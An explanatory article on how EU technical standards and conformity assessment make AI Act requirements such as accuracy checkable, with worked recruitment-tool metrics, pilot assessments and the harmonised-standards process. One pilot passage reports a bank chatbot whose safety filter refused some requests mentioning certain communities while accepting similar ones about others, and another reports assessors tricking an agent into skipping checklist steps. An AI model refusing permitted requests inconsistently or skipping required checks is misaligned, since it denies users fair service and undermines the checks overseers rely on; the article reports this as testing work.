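# Technical standards and the assessment of AI systems against legal requirements

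## Requirements, standards and assessment: the basic terms

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually state technical requirements in general terms. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the makers of certain systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a figure or a way to measure it. European lawmakers rely on technical standards to supply this detail. These are documents in which companies, public authorities, researchers and other interested parties agree on definitions, specifications and methods. Whether two people assessing a system's compliance with the same law reach the same verdict depends a good deal on how much of this detail exists.

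A requirement is what a system, or the organisation behind it, must achieve under a law or rule. In the AI Act that organisation is usually the provider, which develops the system (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name.

The word "standard" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It usually means a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, a definition given in *Standard*, a page from HZN, Croatia's national standards body. A company's own test is therefore not a standard, and neither is a research benchmark, even if many laboratories run it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs how Europe makes standards, also includes in its definition that compliance "is not compulsory".

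Conformity assessment is a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The vocabulary notes that the demonstration can also have a negative result. The requirements may be detailed or general, and the difference affects what an assessor can do. Testing requires a set procedure for determining a characteristic of a product. In an inspection, the inspector examines the product and compares it with detailed requirements or, where the requirements are general, relies on professional judgement. An audit gathers information about a product, a process or a management system and evaluates how far it fulfils requirements defined beforehand. An assessor who has only the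 phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" to go on can therefore still reach a verdict, but it will rest on professional judgement, as in an inspection against general requirements.

The assessor may be the provider, a customer or an independent body, and ISO/IEC call these first-party, second-party and third-party assessment. Suppose a bank buys software for scoring loan applicants. The vendor tests the software before selling it (first party), the bank tests it on its own loan records (second party), and an outside laboratory with no stake in its sale or use also tests it (third party). All three could use the same test method, but they have different interests in the result. A consultant who works for the vendor and under its control counts as a first-party assessor, even if not an employee. ISO/IEC class consumer-protection regulators as second-party assessors because they represent users'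 interests. In EU product law, a notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has officially designated to assess products under a given law. Accreditation is official confirmation that an assessor is competent to do a defined kind of assessment.

### Four kinds of standard

Vocabulary standards define terms. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989. According to NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, it sets out concepts and terminology for use in other standards and in communication between the people concerned.

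Management-system standards set out how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how to set up a management system for AI. It covers responsibilities, processes and records, but does not set a performance level for what the organisation sells.

Product performance standards state what the product itself has to achieve. For AI the nearest thing is a set of accuracy specifications that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested for high-risk systems. Even these may contain few numbers. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every such system, and that their main job would be to govern how providers choose them. (A metric is the quantity a test produces, such as the share of correct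 answers. The threshold is the value at which the system passes.)

Test-method standards give a procedure for measuring a property, in enough detail for different laboratories to follow it. The accuracy standards that European drafters were working on in 2024, for computer vision and for systems that process language, come closest to this type.

One document can belong to several of these kinds. Under the European Union's 2012 regulation, a technical specification may set out performance levels, terminology, test methods and conformity assessment procedures. So the title of a standard is a poor guide to whether an assessor can measure anything with it.

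### Who writes standards, and what consensus means

Most international standards work on AI takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and the IEC set up in 2017 and run jointly. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, SC 42's programme includes data, trustworthiness, governance and the testing of AI systems. The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards bodies, usually one per country, and they take part in drafting through committees like SC 42. Outside organisations can follow the work as liaisons, as the European Commission does.

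Europe has three recognised standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC work through national bodies, whereas companies and other organisations take part directly in ETSI. Since 2022, however, EU law has allowed only representatives of the national bodies to decide whether to adopt a standard that the European Commission has requested, even within ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas in which it has asked the two organisations for standards, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The drafters prefer to build on international standards and can adopt them whole, but only where they fit the Act. The Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit because its goals and definitions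 differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a separate European standard.

The relevant public body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose *Conformity assessment* page describes its legal task as coordinating the standards and conformity assessment work of federal, state and local government. CEN and CENELEC have a different role under the AI Act, which is to write standards that the Commission has requested to support that particular law. The Commission adopted its formal request in May 2023, according to the JRC, well before the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act.

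Most participants enter the system through national standards bodies. According to *Standard Setting*, a guide to the European process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), firms, government departments and civil-society groups join a national committee, typically for a fee. The committee decides the country's comments and votes, and it can send experts to the European working groups that write the text. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts. Large companies can spare staff for years of drafting more easily than charities or universities can, and critics complain that well-resourced technology companies dominate the system.

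Consensus is weaker than unanimity. Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, it "requires the resolution of substantial objections", which leaves room for members who would have preferred something else. In Europe, a complete draft goes to the national bodies for comment, and their comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise or reject a comment outright, at the risk that the country concerned votes against the final text. It can also drop the disputed material, and a numerical pass mark is an obvious candidate for removal because it determines whose products pass. Pouget and colleagues point out that a standard approved in this way may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

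Providers may choose not to follow a standard, partly because of trade policy. Voluntary application is among the principles for standards that the World Trade Organization recognises and that the European Union has written into its own rules. Another reason is that the legislature sets the outcome a product must achieve, while technical experts describe one accepted way to achieve it and can revise the standard when the state of the art changes. A provider with a better way may use it, but loses the presumption of conformity, the legal effect by which following certain European standards counts as meeting the corresponding requirements unless an authority shows otherwise. The provider must then interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation. Standards can therefore be less voluntary in practice than in law, particularly for a small firm without lawyers, and a contract can make any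 standard binding on those who sign it.

### The chain in a mature field

The rules on lead in food and toys show how requirements, standards and assessment fit together in an established field. In food safety, as Pouget and colleagues describe it, experts can define the risk from a certain food as acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a given number of parts per million of lead. EU law similarly limits how much lead may migrate out of a toy's material, and a published European standard, EN 71-3, specifies how to extract and measure that lead. An accredited laboratory carries out the procedure, and the toy meets the lead requirement if the measured value is under the limit.

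The people at the end of this chain need skill, but they do not have to decide how much lead is too much for a child or how to measure the amount, because others settled both questions earlier and in public. A second laboratory can repeat the test, and if its result differs, the manufacturer and the authority at least know what they are disagreeing about.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts writing standards for the AI Act can produce similar numbers. The Act covers too many different products, and most of them have no long record of use from which to derive a safe level. They expect the standards instead to describe processes that call for expert judgement. Their forecast concerns a first generation of standards, and numbers may be easier to set for narrower types of system, but it fits the JRC's warning about accuracy thresholds.

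### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists or those that form part of certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples: software that sorts CVs for recruiters, the scoring of exams, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies the requirements to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028.

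Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, and Article 17 concerns the organisation that provides it.

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Data | Use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and look for harmful bias in them |
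| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs relevant events |
| 13 | Transparency | Give the organisations that use the system enough information to understand its abilities, limits and outputs |
| 14 | Human oversight | Make it possible for people to supervise the system and override it |
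| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each |
| 17 | Quality management | Run an internal system that keeps products in compliance, including after they are on the market |

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. An assessor can tell whether a log exists more easily than whether it records the right events. Compliance with Article 9 depends on what counts as "acceptable", and a standard would have to specify, among other things, acceptable to whom.

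Article 15 is the most plainly quantitative of the eight. Its full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings, and the Article mentions backup plans as one means of achieving this. The passage on cybersecurity is more specific. It names particular attacks, such as tampering with training data or feeding a model inputs designed to mislead it, but does not set a required level of resistance to them.

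The Act narrows the matter a little. One of its opening explanatory paragraphs, available in Mishcon's *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so customers can at least see which measures the provider chose. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that many were missing in 2024. Article 9, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they must set the pass mark before running the test.

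The choice of metric and threshold is still open. A company that sells CV-sorting software could measure how often the software agrees with a recruiter's past decisions, or how often it passes over a qualified applicant. It could set the pass mark at 80 or 95 per cent agreement, declare the figure in the instructions, and argue that either level was appropriate.

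## What a standard must supply before a requirement can be checked

Before an assessor can check a general requirement, someone must specify five things: the property that the requirement concerns, the metric, the test method that produces a value of the metric, the acceptance threshold, and the form in which the evidence reaches the assessor. Each depends on the ones before it. The company that sells the CV-sorting software has chosen a metric and an acceptance threshold, but an assessor who wants to check its claim of "appropriate" accuracy also needs the other three. For example, a threshold of 80 per cent means little until the assessor knows what the percentage counts and which applicants it was measured on.

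*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides the accuracy requirement into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and what value to accept. It calls these choices "techno-normative" because each involves both a technical decision and a judgement about which errors other people should put up with. Drafters of standards already use a coarser division. ISO/IEC guidance, revised in February 2026, separates requirements for a product, methods for a single activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole. It also lists the comparability of results among its principles.

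### One recruitment tool, five decisions

Suppose a recruitment tool screens 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are suitable for the job. It selects 800 of the suitable applicants and rejects the other 200. It also selects 900 unsuitable applicants and rejects the other 8,100. The table compares it with a tool that rejects everyone.

| Metric | What it measures | Recruitment tool | Rejecting everyone |
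|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all decisions | 89% | 90% |
| Recall | Share of suitable applicants that the tool finds | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 47% | Undefined, as it selects nobody |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on suitable and on unsuitable applicants | 85% | 50% |

An employer who rejected every application without reading it would thus be more accurate than the tool. The effect appears whenever one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

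The word "accuracy" in the AI Act can be read broadly. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the Commission takes a similar view in its request to the standards bodies. Statistical accuracy is then one possible metric among several. This reading is sensible, but it makes the choice of metric depend on the system's purpose. If a hiring tool shortlists applications for a recruiter who reads everything it selects, a wrong selection wastes a few minutes. If the employer invites everyone it selects to an interview, the same error is much more serious. Assessors who agree to measure accuracy without also agreeing on the purpose may measure different things and not notice, because they will all report their results as "accuracy".

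Robustness is even harder to define. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found that in computer vision alone, researchers have used the word for performance on unseen test images, generalisation to new kinds of data, coping with corrupted images and resistance to deliberate attack. They suggest that anyone who calls a system robust should say which aspect of its performance has to stay stable and under what changes.

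Once the property is clear, the assessor needs a number to measure it. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the tool, with 1,100 errors, does slightly worse than blanket rejection, with 1,000. One correction that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss is to multiply one kind of error by a factor, *U*, that reflects its relative importance. If missing a suitable applicant is *U* times as bad as selecting an unsuitable one, the weighted error total is 200*U* + 900 for the tool and 1,000*U* for blanket rejection. The tool's total is lower when *U* exceeds 1.125.

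Now suppose the vendor can make the tool stricter, so that it finds only 600 suitable applicants but wrongly selects only 300 others. Accuracy rises to 93 per cent and precision to 67 per cent, while recall falls to 60 per cent. The stricter version's errors weigh 400*U* + 300, so it is better if *U* is below 3 and worse if *U* is above 3. Testing the tool on applicants cannot establish the right value of *U*, which depends on how much a lost job opportunity matters compared with a recruiter's time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists would reject any exchange rate that weighs a patient's death against something else.

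Combined scores tend to bury this judgement. A common one, the F-score, merges precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into a single figure:

*F* = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A larger β gives recall more weight. On the same 10,000 decisions, the recruitment tool scores 51 per cent with β at 0.5, 59 per cent with β at 1 and 70 per cent with β at 2. An assessor who receives only the final figure would have to work backwards to find out whose interests the weighting favours. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids that, but requires a threshold for each.

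Which metric matters most also depends on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a shoplifting detector. Precision matters most for the filter, because letting through one harmful video is worse than losing several harmless ones. The detector's operator may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. If each assessor chooses the metric alone, a vendor can pick an assessor whose metric favours its product.

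The test method can affect the result as much as the choice of metric does. Suppose a second laboratory tests the recruitment tool on a pool in which half the applicants are suitable, and the tool still finds 80 per cent of suitable applicants and wrongly selects 10 per cent of the others. Precision rises from 47 to 89 per cent, and accuracy falls from 89 to 85 per cent. Both laboratories' figures are correct for the pools they used, and only someone who knows which pool is more like the employer's real applicants can say which figures to use.

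A laboratory also has to decide who counts as suitable. It could treat recruiters' past decisions as correct or ask a panel to reread the applications, and the tool might perform well against the first benchmark and only moderately against the second. The laboratory then has to build a test set that represents the people concerned. The usual technique is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each subset of the data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a developer who stratifies by gender, ethnicity, age and outcome at once needs a very large dataset. With a smaller one, the proportions may be right for each characteristic on its own but wrong for combinations, so that poor performance for Black women, for example, goes undetected.

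Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems whose robustness was tested in different ways. Both use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images, one looking for kidney cancer in tissue slides and the other for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The kidney researchers attacked their system with six kinds of deliberate image manipulation, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams used the same metric to compare how well their system separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change. Each team had a plausible reason for its method, but nobody could tell from their results which system was more robust.

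After measuring a value, the assessor still needs a threshold to compare it with. If the threshold is based on human performance, someone must decide which humans to use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a melanoma detector should match the average dermatologist or the best, and show that the answer depends on how the detector is used. If a hospital uses it to replace a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should probably do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. The provider must also decide whether the system has to meet the threshold for every subgroup, and how to treat a result that may exceed the threshold only because of measurement error. Without guidance on these questions, an assessor can justify being lenient or strict equally well. A rule can settle the earlier steps and still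 leave the threshold open, as New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools did when it prescribed a calculation without a pass mark.

The Act itself supplies more for the last step, evidence, than for the others. *Article 11* requires clear and comprehensive technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its minimum contents. These include the metrics, the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used, and explain why its metrics are appropriate.

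However, this list of headings does not specify how much detail to give or what makes an explanation convincing. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on technical documentation with a section on the suitability of performance parameters, and guidance of this kind may make Spanish files more consistent. Without some shared format, one provider might submit complete logs and another only a short summary, which would leave the assessor to trust conclusions that complete logs would have allowed them to check.

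### Two assessors and one set of numbers

Suppose two careful assessors receive the first recruitment tool's results. One takes the tool's purpose to be helping recruiters find good people among more applications than they can read. She therefore looks at recall and compares the tool with the company's present practice, in which recruiters skim the applications and find 70 per cent of the suitable ones. The tool finds 80 per cent, so she passes it.

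The other assessor learns that the employer interviews everyone the tool selects, so he looks at precision. He thinks at least half of those people should be suitable. The tool's precision is 47 per cent, so he fails it. He might add that the tool is less accurate overall than rejecting everyone would be.

The two assessors agree on every number. Each can defend their verdict by pointing to the intended purpose and the state of the art, the Act's reference points, and nothing in Article 15 shows either of them to be wrong. If a standard for this kind of tool had required only a recall of at least 75 per cent, both would have passed the tool. If it had also required a precision of at least 50 per cent, both would have failed the tool. The assessors would have agreed in either case, but the standard might still have been a bad one.

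### Assessment without agreed standards

The example supports the claim that, without agreed standards, people can assess an AI system against the law but their results will not be consistent or comparable. People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can make such an assessment until those standards exist, which the example does not support.

EU law assumes that compliance with a requirement can be assessed without a standard. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, and list any other standards and specifications it used. According to the Commission's general guide to product rules, legislators should word requirements precisely enough for authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite this guidance but doubt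 that "appropriate level of accuracy" is that precise. A provider may still choose not to apply harmonised standards, but it then needs some other way to convince an assessor that it meets the requirements.

One way is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The vendor of the recruitment tool might start from the claim that the tool is accurate enough to pre-sort applications for a recruiter. It would then divide this into smaller claims: that the tool loses few suitable applicants, that recruiters catch its wrong selections, and that it performs about equally well for men and women. It would support each with test results or records and state the risk that remains. An assessor can challenge any link in the argument. For example, if recruiters approve whatever the tool selects, the second claim fails, and so does the main claim.

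Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, consider assurance cases suitable for AI because engineers often cannot explain a model's inner workings well enough to prove it safe, and have to argue from tests and statistics. The provider would update the case whenever it retrained the model or the operating conditions changed. But they add that assurance cases need a common template and vocabulary so that assessors can understand and challenge the logic. An assurance case also cannot supply a threshold that two vendors would share. If a vendor claims that "the tool loses few suitable applicants", the case lets an assessor see and dispute what the vendor counts as "few", but another vendor could use a different figure.

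Two pilot assessments also count against the strong claim. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tested a customer-service chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They began with seven demographic categories and expanded the list to eleven after talking to the bank's staff. The customer-service team then sketched more than a hundred test challenges in English, French and German, which led to thousands of test runs. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests that mentioned certain communities while accepting similar requests about others, and the bank decided to adapt it.

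In the other pilot, the Italian start-up Covenance brought an AI agent that helps companies assess data-protection risks to a test run of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems. The agent was not high-risk, but Covenance asked for accuracy and robustness tests anyway. Assessors compared an American language model with a European one in three languages and tried to trick the agent into skipping parts of its checklist. It was vulnerable at first, and Covenance added safeguards. The team had no data-protection experts, so the assessors wrote the test cases themselves and assumed what the correct answers were. Covenance had to pay for the computing, which limited the amount of testing.

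Both assessments found real faults that the companies acted on, which is enough to refute the strong claim. But they were closer to diagnostic examinations than to conformity verdicts. Buscemi and colleagues report what the tests revealed and what the companies changed, but do not set a level of bias or robustness that either system had to meet to pass. A different team at the bank could reasonably have stopped at seven categories and might have missed some of the inconsistencies.

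### A self-certification with a private catalogue

A provider that wants more structure than an empty assurance case offers can use a catalogue of questions and criteria from a private or research organisation. One of the best known is the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors break each dimension into risks, criteria and measures, and collect evidence for each criterion.

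Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to facial emotion recognition software from an art installation. In the installation, a webcam films a visitor watching an interactive film, and the plot changes according to the emotion the software detects. The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it as a baseline, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They tested two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and did not have time to test others that they had also rated as medium risk.

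The baseline model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. Earlier documentation had made the model look acceptable, but testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an even spread over the four emotions. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four answers. The researchers could not test fairness because the images had no labels for gender, race or age.

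They then built a larger network, added a third collection of faces, and labelled the images by demographic group. The improved model had these results:

| Measure | Result | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 68.19% | Above the 60% minimum |
| Confidence | 78.7% | Substantially improved |
| Gap between women and men | 3.56 percentage points | Acceptable |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points | Acceptable |
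| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.61% | Known limitation |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% | Acceptable, because the installation can control blur |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system satisfied the catalogue for both dimensions. The catalogue helped because it made them look for demographic data that they did not have, and because technical testing exposed a weakness that the accuracy figure had hidden. But the verdict depended on a 60 per cent minimum and a limit on the gap between groups, and they give no outside source for either. With a minimum of 70 per cent, or a maximum racial gap of five points, the same model would have failed.

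They left the weak result for older people as it was, because they could find no more training images and the elderly were not the installation's main audience. They write that a developer would have to solve the problem before certification for other uses. The judgement seems fair for an art installation, but another assessor could just as fairly have refused.

The choice of metric also mattered. The researchers treated higher confidence as an improvement, but the new model's confidence is about ten points above its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, so an assessor who wanted calibration could have counted this gap as a fault. The two accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, because the baseline result comes from two collections of images and the later one from a dataset that includes a third.

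Autischer and colleagues say the exercise falls short of conformity with the AI Act for two main reasons. When they wrote, the harmonised standards were still in development, so the system could not gain a presumption of conformity by meeting them. The catalogue is also neither a harmonised standard nor the assessment procedure that the Act requires, which ends in a formal EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It would first have to check that the use is legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes.

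Some of the same researchers have since proposed using the catalogue for job matching, a field close to the recruitment example. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) would use it to look for bias in how a chatbot turns a candidate's words into a list of skills. The findings would then inform the fairness thresholds for the recommendations that follow. They too describe this as preparation for compliance, not certification. A job platform that worked this way would have explicit thresholds, which is better than having none, but a rival platform with different historical data might set different ones.

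### How well the weaker claim holds up

Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof that a system is adequate, and assessors have to judge evidence that takes a different form each time. Buscemi and colleagues similarly expect that if each operator translates the law into tests in its own way, the results will be hard to compare across companies, sectors or member states. They also point out that there is often no consensus on the threshold for compliance for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability, so much will depend on expert judgement.

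The same problem occurs in research fields without any legal requirement. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) describes a field in which studies of music-generating systems use so many methods and metrics that their results are not comparable, and nobody can draw meaningful conclusions about progress. According to the survey, researchers would need to share assessment targets, methods, public test data and a basic set of metrics, which are roughly the first three steps of the chain. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) contrasts machine learning with educational and psychological testing, where professional bodies have agreed how to define what a test measures and how to validate it. AI researchers have common software for running tests but no widely adopted framework for developing and validating them,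 so two laboratories can run a benchmark in exactly the same way without knowing whether it measures the right thing.

All this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies had two independent teams assess the same system under the AI Act and counted how often their verdicts differed. The recruitment example shows that opposite verdicts are possible, but not how often they would occur. Assessors who trained together and read the same guidance might agree more often than the theory suggests.

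The agreement does not have to come from a recognised standards body either. If every provider of recruitment tools used one private catalogue with the same metrics and thresholds, their results would be comparable, whatever the catalogue's legal status. The survey on music calls only for "de-facto" standards, meaning common practice. A recognised standard may also leave the important steps undecided. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness to cover procedure and documentation, and to let providers, and ultimately the enforcement authorities, decide how much error is acceptable. Two assessors could follow such a standard and still disagree about the recruitment tool, but their documents would have the same format, so they could quickly find where they disagree.

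So the weaker claim is right in substance, but consistent assessment requires agreement on all five steps for a given kind of system. A standard contributes to the extent that it settles those steps.

### The risk of standardising too early

Some researchers worry that standards could specify too much. If a committee writes today's test into a standard, laboratories will buy the equipment for it and providers will build products to pass it, so a better method may struggle to replace it. Bisconti and Galisai, who favour standards, concede that evaluation practice is immature. Systems can often score well on benchmarks through superficial pattern-matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A standard based on such a benchmark would produce consistent results without measuring what it was meant to measure.

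The objection also comes up in more specialised fields. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which concerns research into the inner workings of neural networks, addresses the worry that formal rules could restrict methods or discourage exploration in such a young field. It proposes starting with open discussion and drafts that researchers keep revising. Early attempts will be imperfect, but they reveal disagreements, and a field that waits may become too large and varied to organise later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers start with guidelines and turn selected ones into formal requirements as the field matures, such as registering a trial's plan before running it. The precedent is a set of openness guidelines for scientific journals, proposed in 2015 and substantially revised in 2025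 after a decade of use.

Delay in setting a standard can also cause lock-in. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), if the formal bodies are too slow, the practices of large companies become the standard by default and are then hard to replace. A vendor with most of the market for recruitment tools could establish its preferred metric this way, without the comments and votes that a standards committee requires.

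Tamponi and colleagues propose separating the content of standards that lasts from the content that soon goes out of date. General standards would hold the principles and terminology, more specific standards would cover the risks in each domain, and an online repository would list current tests and benchmarks. Providers could suggest new methods for the repository as technology changed. This division fits the five steps fairly well. A definition of recall or a format for test reports is unlikely to be out of date in three years, but a list of attacks on image classifiers may well be. Thresholds are somewhere in between because they reflect a judgement about harm as well as the state of the art.

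The repository would not remove the problem entirely, because providers' contributions would be informative only and would complement the recommended practices until an official update. A provider that used a newer test instead of the one in the harmonised standard would therefore still lose the presumption of conformity. Official updates could also be slow. The JRC reported in 2024 that committees had struggled to agree even on which new standards to start and what they should cover.

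## How European harmonised standards take legal effect, and why most are late

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities, but only for harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. In early December 2026 the Act had only one such standard, on quality management. Standards for the other nine areas in the Commission's request were late, and the EU had postponed the high-risk requirements partly for that reason.

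Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act draws on these product safety rules and so differs in approach from the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms.

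### From request to legal effect

The Commission starts the process with a formal request, which the standards organisations may decline. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request of May 2023. Two years later, when the Act had its final text and the work was already behind schedule, the Commission replaced that request with the current one, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871).

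The request covers ten areas and requires the standards to include, "where applicable", procedures for testing and validation, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. On its own, this passage would oblige the drafters to supply almost everything an assessor needs. The passage on accuracy is less strict. It requires specifications that make providers select, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics, but the standards need to set particular metrics and levels only "where justified" for certain systems. A standard could therefore satisfy the request and still let the vendor of the recruitment tool choose between recall and precision.

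The Act uses the "state of the art" as one reference point for what is appropriate. In the request for the standards, the term means what practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Drafters may therefore leave out a promising test method because it is too new.

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes the drafts in its working groups. In February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered with the committee as observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems that could later block a standard, but they do not draft or vote.

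When a draft is complete, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry, and anyone can comment through the national standards bodies. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the text. It is now a European standard that a company can buy and follow, but it has no special status under the Act.

For that, the standard needs an annex, usually called Annex ZA, which maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. The request requires the annex to identify any relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the requirement that the other standard addresses. An assessor can use the annex to see which parts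 of the standard have legal weight.

The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and the request. It has used outside consultants for many laws, but for the AI Act it relies on its own AI Office and the JRC. The officials use a checklist that the Commission has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission, the criteria include reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

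So far only EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, has completed this route. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. Under another criterion on the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this literally, since it describes how a company works. But Article 17 requires providers to have such a system, so the Commission presumably applied the criterion somewhat flexibly.

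A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not fully satisfy the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption does not cover

Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. If the vendor of the recruitment tool follows EN 18286 in full, an authority must presume that the vendor's quality management complies, but need not presume the same about the tool's accuracy, its training data or the ability of recruiters to override it.

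The presumption is also only as informative as the standard behind it. If a future accuracy standard required vendors to choose a suitable metric and justify a threshold, one vendor could choose a recall of 75 per cent and another 90 per cent, and both could follow the standard and claim the presumption. Authorities in different countries would treat each vendor in the same way, which would improve consistency, but the two tools would have passed with different levels of recall.

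Most documents from JTC 21 have no such legal effect. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's quality portal. One published document sets out competence requirements for AI ethicists. A document still in preparation will explain how the harmonised standards fit together. It is purely informative and will not lead to a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. A vendor that advertises compliance with "European AI standards" may therefore have gained no legal advantage.

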